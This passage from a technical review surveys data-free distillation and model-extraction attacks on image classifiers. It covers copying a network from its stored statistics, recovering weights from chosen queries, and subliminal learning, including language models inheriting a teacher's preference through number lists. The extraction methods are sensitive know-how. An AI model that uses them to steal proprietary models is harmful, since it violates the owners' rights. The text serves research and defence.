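$$2\alpha\,(\alpha \bar w^2 - s) + 2\alpha\bar w\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{NC}}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{NC}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{sp}} + \sqrt{D}\,\delta_\sigma + \delta_\mu^2 .$$

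Here $\bar w$ is the typical length of a class's weight vector, and $\alpha$ is the factor that turns these vectors into prototypes. The real prototypes give the correct class an average score of $\alpha\bar w^2$, and $s$ is the lowest average score compatible with the synthetic images' classification loss. The first term therefore shrinks as the teacher becomes more confident. The two $\varepsilon$ terms measure how far the real data depart from the last two assumptions. The remaining terms measure the mismatch in the channel variances ($\delta_\sigma$) and means ($\delta_\mu$). $D$ is the number of channels.

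The proof relies on a fixed total variance, which limits activations in every direction, including those the classifier ignores. Suppose a layer has two channels and the prototypes of two classes are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Each channel then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. Let the teacher's score for the first class be the sum of the two channels, which is 2 at the prototype. A synthetic image with activations of $(2,0)$ also scores 2, so the classification loss alone doesn't exclude it. But its squared length is 4 instead of 2, and a balanced set of such images would have a total variance of 4. If the synthetic images must match the means and the total variance, and their average score for their own class must be at least 2, every image must lie exactly on its prototype.

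Statistics from shallow layers provide no such guarantee. To prove this, He and colleagues build a small teacher whose second layer detects combinations of features. In the real images, two parts of an object appear at the same place. In the synthetic images, the same parts appear at different places, and a texture that never occurs in real images makes the teacher confident of the class. Every first-layer channel has the same mean and variance in both sets, and the classification loss is lower on the synthetic images. A linear student with the smallest weights that fit the synthetic images learns only the texture and scores at chance on real images. The two sets do differ in their second-layer statistics.

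The same researchers then matched the statistics of one block of layers at a time on CIFAR-10. They used an existing method that trains a generator to make varied images, and changed only the statistics that the images had to match. One teacher was ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 16 blocks, and the other was ViT-S, a 12-block vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With both teachers, matching a shallow block barely improved the student's accuracy over matching no statistics. Accuracy rose as the matched block got deeper, and matching only the deepest block worked almost as well as matching every layer. They saw the same trend with a third type of network, ConvNeXt, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

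The deepest block of ResNet-34 has two batch-normalisation layers of 512 channels each. Their means and variances amount to 2,048 numbers, out of about 17,000 for the whole network, and all of them are in the model file. ViT-S has no stored statistics, so He and colleagues computed them from all 50,000 real training images. The transformer experiment therefore relies on the training data, and tests whether deep statistics would help a copier who had them.

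The experiments fit the theorem only loosely. The theorem concerns the activations that the classifier averages and uses, whereas the ResNet-34 experiment matched the inputs of two normalisation layers just before that point. The proof also shows that a student can fail on images with perfect deep statistics, so the theorem alone cannot explain why students did well. Presumably the generator's images did not contain misleading backgrounds as consistent as those in the hand-built example.

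This evidence helps resolve the disagreement over whether one layer is enough. Lopes and colleagues concluded in 2017 that one layer leaves the images underconstrained, while Bhardwaj and colleagues replied in 2019 that one layer was sufficient. The answer seems to depend on the layer. The 2019 paper used the pooled activations, which are deep enough to separate the classes and numerous enough to restrict the images. The 2017 paper used the logits, which are deeper still, but ten logits cannot constrain the directions in the pooled activations that don't affect the classifier's output. He and colleagues did not test statistics of the logits, however. Nayak and colleagues also reached 98.77% accuracy on MNIST, which shows that targets at the output can be enough for an easy task.

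### Learning digits from noise

In one experiment, a student learned to recognise digits from images that contain no digits and outputs unrelated to digits. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026).

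The teacher in this experiment is a small fully connected network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher and the student start from identical random weights. The teacher trains on MNIST using only its ten digit outputs, but the auxiliary outputs change too because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student then trains on 60,000 images of random noise to match only the teacher's three auxiliary outputs. The student classifies real digits correctly 55.28% of the time on average, and between 26% and 76% of the time in individual runs. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

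A theorem from the original study explains this for a single small training step. Call the shared starting weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher's loss on digits $L$. One step of gradient descent moves the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T = -\eta\nabla L(\theta_0)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the auxiliary outputs, for one noise image, with respect to the weights. The teacher's auxiliary outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta'$, its weights move by

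$$\Delta_S = \eta' J^{\top} J\,\Delta_T ,$$

and its loss on digits changes by approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{\eta'}{\eta}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher on any input either improves the student's digit recognition or leaves it unchanged. This result requires the student and teacher to share the same starting point. If they started from different random points, their outputs would differ mostly for that reason, and their matrices of derivatives would differ too. The expression would no longer be a square, so imitation could improve or worsen the student's digit recognition.

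The theorem does not cover the many steps of real training, so Kitkana and Arora measured the angle between the gradient the student followed and the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the helpful component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the small but persistent alignment causes the learning.

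*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) extends the analysis to explain why the number of auxiliary outputs and the choice of noise matter. With three auxiliary outputs, one noise image can change the student's digit logits in at most three independent directions, so more outputs transmit more. Li, Ying and colleagues argue that noise works better than structured images because it activates all parts of the hidden layers, whereas structured images may affect parts that have little to do with digits. Their experiments matched both predictions and confirmed that the transfer needs a shared initialization.

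In language models, a student can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal from lists of numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace this to a single direction in the model's activations, which the student learns to imitate. The direction's effect on unrelated text is specific to each model, which would explain why the preference does not pass between different models. Their account does not explain the MNIST result. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They conclude that arbitrary features of the shared weights carry much of the signal.

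A thief who copies a privately trained classifier rarely has its starting weights, which are random numbers that the owner has no reason to publish. The main exception is a model fine-tuned from a public one, since a thief could start from the same public weights. A student with a different architecture could not use the teacher's starting weights even if the thief had them, so subliminal learning cannot explain how the much smaller student in the 2019 experiment learned from dreams. That student had to learn from the teacher's class outputs on informative images.

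### Recovering the weights from chosen queries

Some attackers calculate the teacher's weights from its outputs on chosen queries instead of training a student. They can recover the weights only up to changes that do not affect the output, such as reordering the neurons. The attack requires no training images or realistic pictures, so in principle keeping the data secret offers no protection against it.

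The method exploits the shape of ReLU networks. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, and its slope changes only where some neuron switches on or off. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, describe how attackers search for these switching points. Near such a point $x$, they compare three outputs:

$$f(x+\delta) + f(x-\delta) - 2f(x).$$

This is zero if the network is linear around $x$. If a neuron switches there, the result is proportional to the size of that neuron's response to the small change $\delta$.

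Suppose the network has two inputs and a single hidden neuron, with $f(x) = 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 3)$. The neuron switches at $(1,1)$. From there, increasing $x_1$ by 0.01 gives an output of 0.10, and increasing $x_2$ by 0.01 gives 0.05, so the first weight is twice as large as the second. Increasing both gives 0.15, so the weights have the same sign. Weights of 2 and 1 fit, and because the neuron's input is zero at $(1,1)$, the constant must be $-3$. The overall scale doesn't matter because the next layer's weight can compensate for it.

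The attacker still has to find out which side of the boundary the neuron is active on. This takes a separate step because $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = v + \mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$. A neuron and its mirror image differ only by a linear function, which the three-point test cannot detect. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its output and repeat the procedure on the second layer, and so on.

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues used this approach to extract an MNIST network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries. According to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, attacks then stalled at about the third layer. In deeper layers, the equations often contained too little independent information to determine a neuron's weights, and the attacks could misidentify neurons in later layers as neurons in the target layer. An improved attack by the same team recovered almost all the weights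 of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The copies were accurate to within 0.04% on 73% of the input space. The CIFAR-10 network has about 25,000 parameters, compared with 8.9 million in WRN-40-4. The attacker must also know the architecture, be able to submit any real numbers as input, and receive the raw outputs in 64-bit precision.

Hard labels remove most of this information, but an attacker can still locate the decision boundary, where the label changes, by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels. In a ReLU network this boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at bends where a neuron switches on or off, so the bends provide information about the weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had considered hard labels a defence against exact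 extraction.

Carlini and colleagues published a hard-label attack in 2025 and expected its running time to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the attack can take exponentially many queries in deeper layers when some neurons are almost always active, because the attacker needs to see each neuron switch between active and inactive. They instead infer such a neuron's effect from the next layer, which gives a copy that is correct as long as the neuron stays active.

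The same team later demonstrated the whole attack on trained networks, using only hard labels. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Each copy gave the same label as the original on over 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but this figure does not directly measure fidelity on pictures of digits or clothes. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that even perfect agreement on a set of inputs would not prove that the attacker had found the right weights.

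*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends these attacks to convolutional networks and drops the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. A convolutional neuron responds only to a small patch of its input, so most of its recovered weights are zero, and the pattern of zeros reveals the size and spacing of the filters. The attack recovered the architecture of every network tested, whether the attacker saw raw outputs or only hard labels.

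Large deployed models are still much harder to attack. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that the query-based attacks do not apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which compute in 16-bit precision. Rounding at that precision can hide the tiny differences that the attacks measure. A service that accepts only ordinary image files creates a similar obstacle, because each pixel value has only 256 possible levels.

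Some networks cannot be extracted efficiently by any attacker. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks of width $3k$ require on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values that each input can take. With 8-bit pixels and $k = 10$, that is about $10^{24}$ queries. The attacker has to find the tiny part of the input space where these networks give a non-zero output. Training a student does not avoid such limits. To copy a random network faithfully, a broad class of learning methods that includes gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Trained networks are far from random, which is presumably why distillation often works well in practice.

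## Experiments with the teacher's weights: matching stored statistics

The metadata in *Dream Distillation* came from real images that only the owner had. Yin and colleagues replaced it with the means and variances that batch-normalisation layers store during training, which anyone with the model file already has. Their method, DeepInversion, also turns noise into images by gradient descent, but the target for each image is only a class, and matching the stored statistics keeps the activations realistic.

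### The loss, term by term

For a batch of images $x$ with target classes $y$, DeepInversion minimises

$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}}(x,y) + \alpha_{\mathrm{tv}} R_{\mathrm{tv}}(x) + \alpha_2 \lVert x\rVert_2 + \alpha_f \sum_l \Big( \lVert \mu_l(x)-\hat\mu_l\rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x)-\hat\sigma_l^2\rVert_2 \Big).$$

- The class loss $L_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and the target class. It is low when the teacher confidently assigns the image to that class.
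- The next two terms concern only the pixels. $R_{\mathrm{tv}}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images over speckled ones, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ discourages extreme pixel values.
- The sum runs over the batch-normalisation layers. At layer $l$, $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ contain each channel's mean and variance over all the images and positions in the batch, and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are the values stored in the teacher.

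The $\alpha$ factors set the weight of each term. Without the last term, this is the loss of the older DeepDream method.

The last term applies to the batch as a whole. Suppose a layer has a single channel whose stored mean and variance are both 1, and the batch contains two images, each with two positions in that channel. One image produces activations of 4 and 0, and the other produces 0 and 0. The batch mean matches the stored mean, but the batch variance is 3. The derivative of the variance is 1.5 with respect to the 4 and −0.5 with respect to each 0, so gradient descent lowers the 4 and raises the zeros. If the activations could move freely, a step of 0.1 would give 3.85 and 0.05 for the first image and 0.05 and 0.05 for the second. The mean would still be 1, and the variance would fall to 2.71.

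Only the batch as a whole has to match the stored mean and variance, so the images in it can differ from one another. How each image changes depends partly on the others.

On CIFAR-10, the copier starts an image by choosing a class, such as "horse", and filling the 3,072 pixel values with random noise. The copier runs the image through the teacher in a batch of 256, then compares the teacher's outputs with the target classes and the batch's channel statistics with the stored ones. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the total loss with respect to every pixel value, and the Adam optimiser adjusts the pixels while the teacher's weights stay fixed. The image is finished after 2,000 updates. The student then trains on the image using the teacher's soft label, as in ordinary distillation.

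ImageNet pictures are larger, and Yin and colleagues at first gave each batch 20,000 updates. They later shortened this to 2,000 updates at 112 by 112 pixels, followed by 1,000 more after enlarging the images to 224 by 224. They also clipped the pixels to a range calculated from the average colour and contrast of ImageNet photographs. Those few numbers come from real images, but publishers normally release them with a network because users need them to prepare their own pictures.

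### How much the statistics add

Yin and colleagues added the terms one at a time on CIFAR-10, with two teachers and two kinds of student. VGG-11 is an older, simpler convolutional design than the ResNets.

| Loss for making the images | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| With pixel terms (DeepDream) | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
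| With stored statistics (DeepInversion) | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| *Teacher's own accuracy* | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The class loss alone produces images that look like noise, and a student trained on them does little better than guessing. The teacher still correctly classifies the sample images that Yin and colleagues show for all three methods, so a teacher's confidence in an image does not show that the image is useful for distillation. Matching the stored statistics raised the student's accuracy by 44 to 61 points. A variant that also favors images on which teacher and student disagree brought the ResNet-18 student of ResNet-34 to 93.26%. He and colleagues list 89.69% for plain DeepInversion with the same pair of networks.

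Because each loss term was added to the earlier ones, this experiment can't show how well the statistics work without a class loss. Luo, Sandler and colleagues (2020) tested that in *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation*, using nearly the same loss to train a generator, a network that turns random vectors into images. Their ResNet-34 teacher was 95.05% accurate on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 student reached 77.31% with the class loss and pixel terms, 94.61% with the statistics alone, and 95.02% with everything together.

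So the student learned almost everything from a generator that never had to produce any particular class. This makes sense if, as He and colleagues found, the useful statistics are those of the deepest layers, where the classes are already well separated. The generator seems to matter too. Without the statistics, it gave 77.31%, and optimising each image separately gave 29.98%. The generator may do better because it is convolutional and does not easily produce the pixel-level noise that results from separate optimisation.

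As with Wang's search for the best settings, real photographs may have influenced these results indirectly. Yin and colleagues chose the weights of the loss terms by student accuracy, which they presumably measured on real CIFAR-10 images. A copier could reuse the published settings and hope they suit another teacher.

### ImageNet and the comparison with ordinary photographs

The ImageNet teacher was a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy, and the student was a new network of the same design with random starting weights. Yin and colleagues compared several sources of images:

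| Images the student learned from | Number of images | Training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 90 epochs | 76.1% |
| Real COCO photographs | 127,000 | 90 epochs | 72.3% |
| DeepInversion images | 140,000 | 90 epochs | 68.0% |
| BigGAN images | 215,000 | 90 epochs | 64.0% |
| DeepInversion images | 140,000 | 250 epochs with mixup | 73.8% |

An epoch is one pass through the images, and mixup blends pairs of images to create extra training examples. The best student came within 3.5 points of its teacher without training on any photographs. This result, on a task with 1,000 classes and full-size images, is strong evidence that keeping the training set secret does not protect a network whose weights have leaked.

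With equal training, the student trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained on synthetic images. The 73.8% from synthetic images is above COCO's 72.3%, but it came from longer training and mixup, which might have helped the COCO student as well. As in the 2019 comparison with CIFAR-100, ordinary photographs worked at least as well as synthetic images for training the student.

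BigGAN is a generator trained on the real ImageNet images, so it isn't data-free. Its images score at least 178 on the Inception score, a common measure of how recognisable and varied synthetic images are, while DeepInversion's score 60.6. But the student trained on BigGAN's images was 4 points worse than the one trained on DeepInversion's, so the more realistic images were less useful here.

The order reversed in a different test, on pruning. Yin and colleagues removed some of the filters from a ResNet-50 and retrained what was left to imitate the original:

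| Images for retraining | 20% of filters removed | 50% of filters removed |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepInversion | 72.0% | 55.9% |
| BigGAN | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| COCO | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| Real ImageNet | 74.9% | 69.8% |

The synthetic images nearly repaired the lightly pruned network, but they were 14 points behind real images when half of the filters had been removed. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) freezes the student's batch-norm statistics during retraining, because synthetic images only approximate the real data and could shift those statistics away from the real ones.

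### Do other networks recognise the images?

An inverted image might contain only patterns peculiar to the network that produced it. To check this, Yin and colleagues tested images inverted from a ResNet-50 on four other networks also trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 classified all the images correctly.

| Network | Correct on DeepInversion images | Correct on DeepDream images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
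| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

Images made with the stored statistics contain features that networks with quite different designs use. This is encouraging for distillation, since the student's design may also differ from the teacher's. However, all of these networks had already learned from the same photographs, while a student has to learn the features from the synthetic images.

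The scores are also suspiciously high. ResNet-18 correctly classifies only 69.8% of real ImageNet test photographs, so the synthetic images are much easier than real ones. They probably show typical members of each class and few of the difficult cases that training a student also requires. Yin and colleagues note that the backgrounds are mostly simple, such as green for grass or blue for ocean.

Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that a student learns less when its design differs from the teacher's. Their ImageNet teacher was a ResNet-50 with 75.45% accuracy, and they used the same set of generators for every student.

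| Student | Distilled on synthetic images | Trained on real ImageNet | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.75% | 75.45% | 5.70 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.66% | 68.45% | 13.79 |
| MobileNetV2 | 43.15% | 70.01% | 26.86 |

This weakens the case for compression. Anyone who has the weights can run the original, so the main practical reason to distil it is to get a smaller or different network, and those students lost the most. Luo and colleagues suspect that their generators had adapted to the structure of ResNet-50. In early trials, the generators also generally failed when paired with a different teacher.

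This ImageNet experiment was not strictly data-free either, despite the paper's title. Luo and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of the 1,000 classes and gave it statistics computed from 100 real images of that class, or 100,000 images in all. These statistics are metadata that only an owner can supply. When they computed the class statistics from inverted images instead on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell only from 77.16% to 77.02%. They report no such test on ImageNet.

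A smaller experiment, with ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, does include a version without real images. With one generator and only the stored statistics, the student reached 15.85% accuracy. With a thousand generators and class statistics from real images, it reached 51.82%, close to the 54.99% of a student trained on the real pictures. Both the number of generators and the source of the statistics changed, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the real images.

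### Copying without the stored statistics

Several methods from 2019 use the teacher's weights but ignore the batch-norm statistics. They matter because some teachers have none.

Nayak and colleagues choose plausible outputs and invert them. They treat the classifier's weight vector for each class as a template for that class. If two templates $w_i$ and $w_j$ point in similar directions, the classes probably look alike to the teacher, so they measure similarity with the cosine

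$$C(i,j) = \frac{w_i^{\top} w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}.$$

After rescaling, the similarities become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random targets, each a set of probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the parameters for "cat" are 1 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The average target is proportional to these parameters, so it is 59% cat, 35% dog and 6% truck. Multiplying all three by a constant $\beta$ changes how much the targets vary but not their average. With a small $\beta$, most targets put nearly all the probability on one class, and with a large $\beta$ they stay close to the average. Nayak and colleagues made half of their images with $\beta = 1$ and half with $\beta = 0.1$.

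For each target, the method adjusts a noise image until the teacher's output matches it at a temperature of 20. Students learned much more from these images than from images inverted to give full certainty in a single class, so the similarities carry useful information. But on Fashion-MNIST the student reached only 79.62% accuracy, compared with 89.66% when distilled on the real images, a gap about as large as the one on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 teacher had batch-normalisation layers, but the method didn't use their statistics.

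*Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* trains a generator against the fixed teacher, which takes the place of the network that normally judges whether a generator's images are real. The generator's loss has a confidence term that favours images the teacher assigns clearly to one class, an activation term that favours strong responses just before the classifier, and a balance term that favours equal numbers of images in every class. An experiment on MNIST shows how these work together:

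| Terms in the generator's loss | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 88.01% |
| Activation | 15.95% |
| Confidence | 78.77% |
| Confidence and activation | 42.07% |
| Balance | 88.14% |
| Confidence and balance | 97.25% |
| All of them | 98.20% |

Without the balance term, training the generator gave worse results than leaving it untrained, because its images were concentrated in too few classes. MNIST is also an easy test, since a student trained on random images reached 88% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a student trained on random noise reached only 14.89%.

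In the same study, a ResNet-34 student reached 93.21% on CIFAR-10, against 95.58% for its ResNet-34 teacher. Because this student is the same size as its teacher, it is a better comparison with the 88.5% in *Dream Distillation* than the study's compressed students are. The weights of the loss terms came from a search that used 10,000 real MNIST digits, and the CIFAR experiments kept the same settings, so the search used real images but none from CIFAR.

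### Searching for disagreement

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, train the generator to produce images that increase the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's outputs. The student then takes ten training steps to reduce this divergence. Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of image, the generator has to produce another kind. The student's loss also compares maps of the two networks' internal activations, which adds about two points of accuracy.

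Micaelli and Storkey's CIFAR-10 teacher, WRN-40-2, was 94.73% accurate. One student, WRN-16-2, reached 89.71%, compared with 93.97% for the same network trained on the real images and labels. A smaller student, WRN-16-1, reached 83.69%, compared with 91.04%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, WRN-16-1 reached 94.06%, compared with 95.88% when distilled on all the real images. Micaelli and Storkey tuned their settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them unchanged on SVHN, which is closer to the position of a copier who has no test images.

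Most of the generator's images are high-frequency patterns that people can't recognize as anything. The teacher gives its top class an average probability of about 0.8 on them, and the student gives its own top class about 0.3. The student therefore learns mostly from images near its own decision boundaries.

Surprisingly, a student trained only on synthetic images matched the teacher more closely on altered photographs than a student distilled on the real training set. Micaelli and Storkey started with real test photographs that the teacher and student classified alike, then altered each one in small steps until the student assigned it to a different class. At every step they compared the probabilities that the two networks gave to the new class. On CIFAR-10 the average difference was 0.22 for the student trained on synthetic images and 0.68 for the one distilled on real images. On SVHN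 the figures were 0.09 and 0.64.

So the less accurate copy was a much better guide to how the original responds to altered images. A student trained this way could be more useful to an attacker doing reconnaissance than its accuracy suggests. The size of the gap depends on the length and number of the steps, though Micaelli and Storkey saw the same trend with other settings.

### Teachers without batch normalisation

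Many newer image networks, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt, use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. It computes a fresh mean and variance for each image, both during training and afterwards, so the network stores no statistics for the last term of DeepInversion's loss to match.

He and colleagues measured the consequences in 2026 by comparing older methods with their own, UniDFKD, on 24 combinations of teacher, student and image collection. The strongest older method on average was NAYER, which gives its generator a numerical representation of each class name. The table shows some of the combinations in which the teacher and student have related designs. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, so guessing would score 1%.

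| Image collection | Teacher and student | Student trained on real images | DeepInversion | NAYER | UniDFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet (batch norm) | 95.20% | 89.69% | 95.21% | 95.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 94.01% | 53.34% | 85.86% | 93.91% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet (batch norm) | 84.72% | 55.98% | 78.60% | 83.08% |
| ImageNet-100 | ConvNeXt | 86.27% | 19.36% | 39.10% | 83.40% |
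| ImageNet-100 | Vision transformer | 83.20% | 3.60% | 39.30% | 71.16% |
| ImageNet-100 | Swin transformer | 88.30% | 3.28% | 29.76% | 71.00% |

With a batch-norm teacher on CIFAR-10, the best synthetic images train a student about as well as real images do. UniDFKD's student correctly classifies 13 more of the 10,000 test images than the student trained on real data, and NAYER's also matches it. But that reference student learned from true labels, without a teacher, and distillation on real images usually does slightly better. He and colleagues also report the best accuracy each student reached on real test images during training, and a copier without such images would not know when to stop training.

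DeepInversion scored 3.60% on the vision transformer, barely better than guessing. In this test it ran without its statistics term, leaving roughly the DeepDream loss, so the low score mainly reflects how much the method depended on that term.

Normalisation is not the only difficulty. When the teacher was a ResNet with batch norm and the student was a small vision transformer, DeepInversion scored only 15.58% on ImageNet-100. UniDFKD scored 70.32%, 13 points below the same student trained on real images. Some older methods also work fairly well on simple tasks without stored statistics. NAYER, for example, scored 85.86% on CIFAR-10. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) reports a student that learned the correct classes from a three-layer toy network without batch norm. It did so by searching for disagreement with the teacher, much as Micaelli and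 Storkey's student did.

### Replacing the missing statistics

UniDFKD replaces the stored statistics with general knowledge about the classes and about photographs, but it still matches batch-norm statistics when the teacher has them, including in the 95.33% result.

Information about the classes comes from text. Given only a class name, the large language model DeepSeek-V4 writes 200 captions of scenes that might contain that class. A text encoder turns each caption into a vector. He and colleagues sort the vectors for each class into seven clusters and keep the 15 closest to each centre, which removes odd captions but preserves variety. For every image, the generator receives one of these vectors at each of its stages. NAYER supplies its text only at the beginning, so later layers can lose it more easily.

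UniDFKD uses the fact that the main object in a photograph tends to be near the middle. Before the teacher combines its last features into a single output, each position in the image has its own feature vector. Multiplying this vector by the classifier's weights for a class gives a score for how strongly that position supports the class, and the scores for all positions form a map. UniDFKD trains the generator so that the average map over a batch resembles a smooth bump near the centre.

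The student then learns to match both the teacher's map for each image and the teacher's output probabilities. He and colleagues proved that a student can give the right answers on synthetic images by relying on the background, and matching the maps addresses this failure. On 1,000 real test photographs, the similarity between the student's maps and the teacher's averaged 0.869 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.508 for a student trained with NAYER.

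He and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, with a vision transformer as teacher and a smaller one as student:

| Parts of UniDFKD in use | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.45% |
| Text only | 89.77% |
| Both uses of the maps, without text | 92.69% |
| Everything | 93.91% |

The language model helps but is not essential here. Without its captions, the student still beat NAYER by almost seven points and came within 1.3 points of the 94.01% from real images. This matters for what "no data" means, because a language model brings in outside knowledge, and the usual text encoder, CLIP, was trained on captioned pictures. Replacing CLIP with an encoder trained only on text barely changed the accuracy, which was 93.91% on CIFAR-10 either way and 70.44% against 70.41% on CIFAR-100. The images therefore do not seem to depend on CLIP's visual knowledge. The copier does need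 to know the class names, which a model file does not always include.

The assumption about the centre suits photographs of single objects. He and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for crowded scenes, satellite images and pathology slides. On CIFAR-10, using a flat target for the average map lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, while a target that pushed the evidence towards the edges lowered it by 3.3. A copier who doesn't know where objects usually appear might therefore do well enough with the flat target, though the experiments did not include medical images.

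Batch normalisation in a finished network is only a fixed rescaling, so as a simple precaution an owner can merge it into the neighbouring weights and delete the separate means and variances from the file. This would stop DeepInversion in its original form, but probably not UniDFKD, which came within three points of the result with real data on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design without such statistics.

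### Full ImageNet without stored statistics

The evidence is much more limited for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. He and colleagues considered it impractical to synthesise as many images as the real training set contains, so they tested roughly 13,000 and 64,000 images (1% and 5% of that number). With a vision transformer as teacher and a smaller one as student, UniDFKD reached 19.18% accuracy with the smaller set and 36.32% with the larger, while NAYER reached 2.68% and 18.27%.

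UniDFKD is clearly better, but its 36% accuracy is far below the 73.8% that DeepInversion achieved with a ResNet-50. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepInversion used batch-norm statistics, more than twice as many images and a student as large as its teacher. Accuracy rose steeply from the smaller image budget to the larger, so the method could probably exceed 36% with more images.

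*IDeaL* (2026) studies students that learn from several teachers at once. It avoids inversion by using procedural images, which are generated by fixed rules without a teacher or photographs. For comparison, it also distils on real ImageNet photographs, where cutting the set from a million images to 100,000 barely affected the results. If this also holds for distillation from a single teacher, a copier could use fewer synthetic images than there were photographs in the original training set, provided the synthetic images were as informative as real ones.

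## Ablation experiments: image variety, student accuracy and computing cost

An ablation experiment removes or adds one part of a method and measures how much the result changes. In data-free distillation, several parts help because they make the synthetic images more varied. Someone copying a network can generate as many images as computing time allows, but the student network learns little more from a thousand nearly identical images of a frog than from one.

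### Why inverted images resemble one another

The basic inversion loss does not reward an image for differing from earlier ones. Fang, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* that many images satisfy the loss, so the search can keep returning to the same easy solutions, a problem known as mode collapse. Matching batch-norm statistics requires some variation within a batch, but each new batch can repeat the last. The DeepInversion frogs shown in their paper have similar colours and backgrounds.

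Yin and colleagues suggest two causes. A classifier mainly keeps the features that separate the classes, so inversion recovers a bear's head in detail but little of its surroundings. Every image also starts from noise with the same distribution, which may lead the search to similar images.

Generators can collapse even more severely, because one network of limited size has to produce every image. The problem also varies by class. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, sampled a CIFAR-10 generator partway through training and found recognisable birds and frogs, but only abstract noise for weaker classes. They attribute this to the teacher, which is more accurate on some classes than others and so guides the generator unevenly.

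Repetition among the synthetic images matters because the student may still disagree with the teacher on any kind of image it has not seen. *Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access* (Braun, Mundt and Kersting, 2024) illustrates this with a teacher that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Synthetic points generated only to maximise the teacher's confidence lie far from the curved boundary, and a straight line separates them perfectly. The student learns that line and misclassifies many of the original points.

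### Three measures of variety

Coverage is the share of real images that have a synthetic image nearby in a network's feature space. "Nearby" usually means closer than the real image's $k$-th nearest real neighbour. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports coverage for a copier who starts with a few real CIFAR-10 images. Those images alone cover 0.18 of the teacher's training set, images from a standard generator trained on them cover 0.29, and images from the paper's own method cover 0.42.

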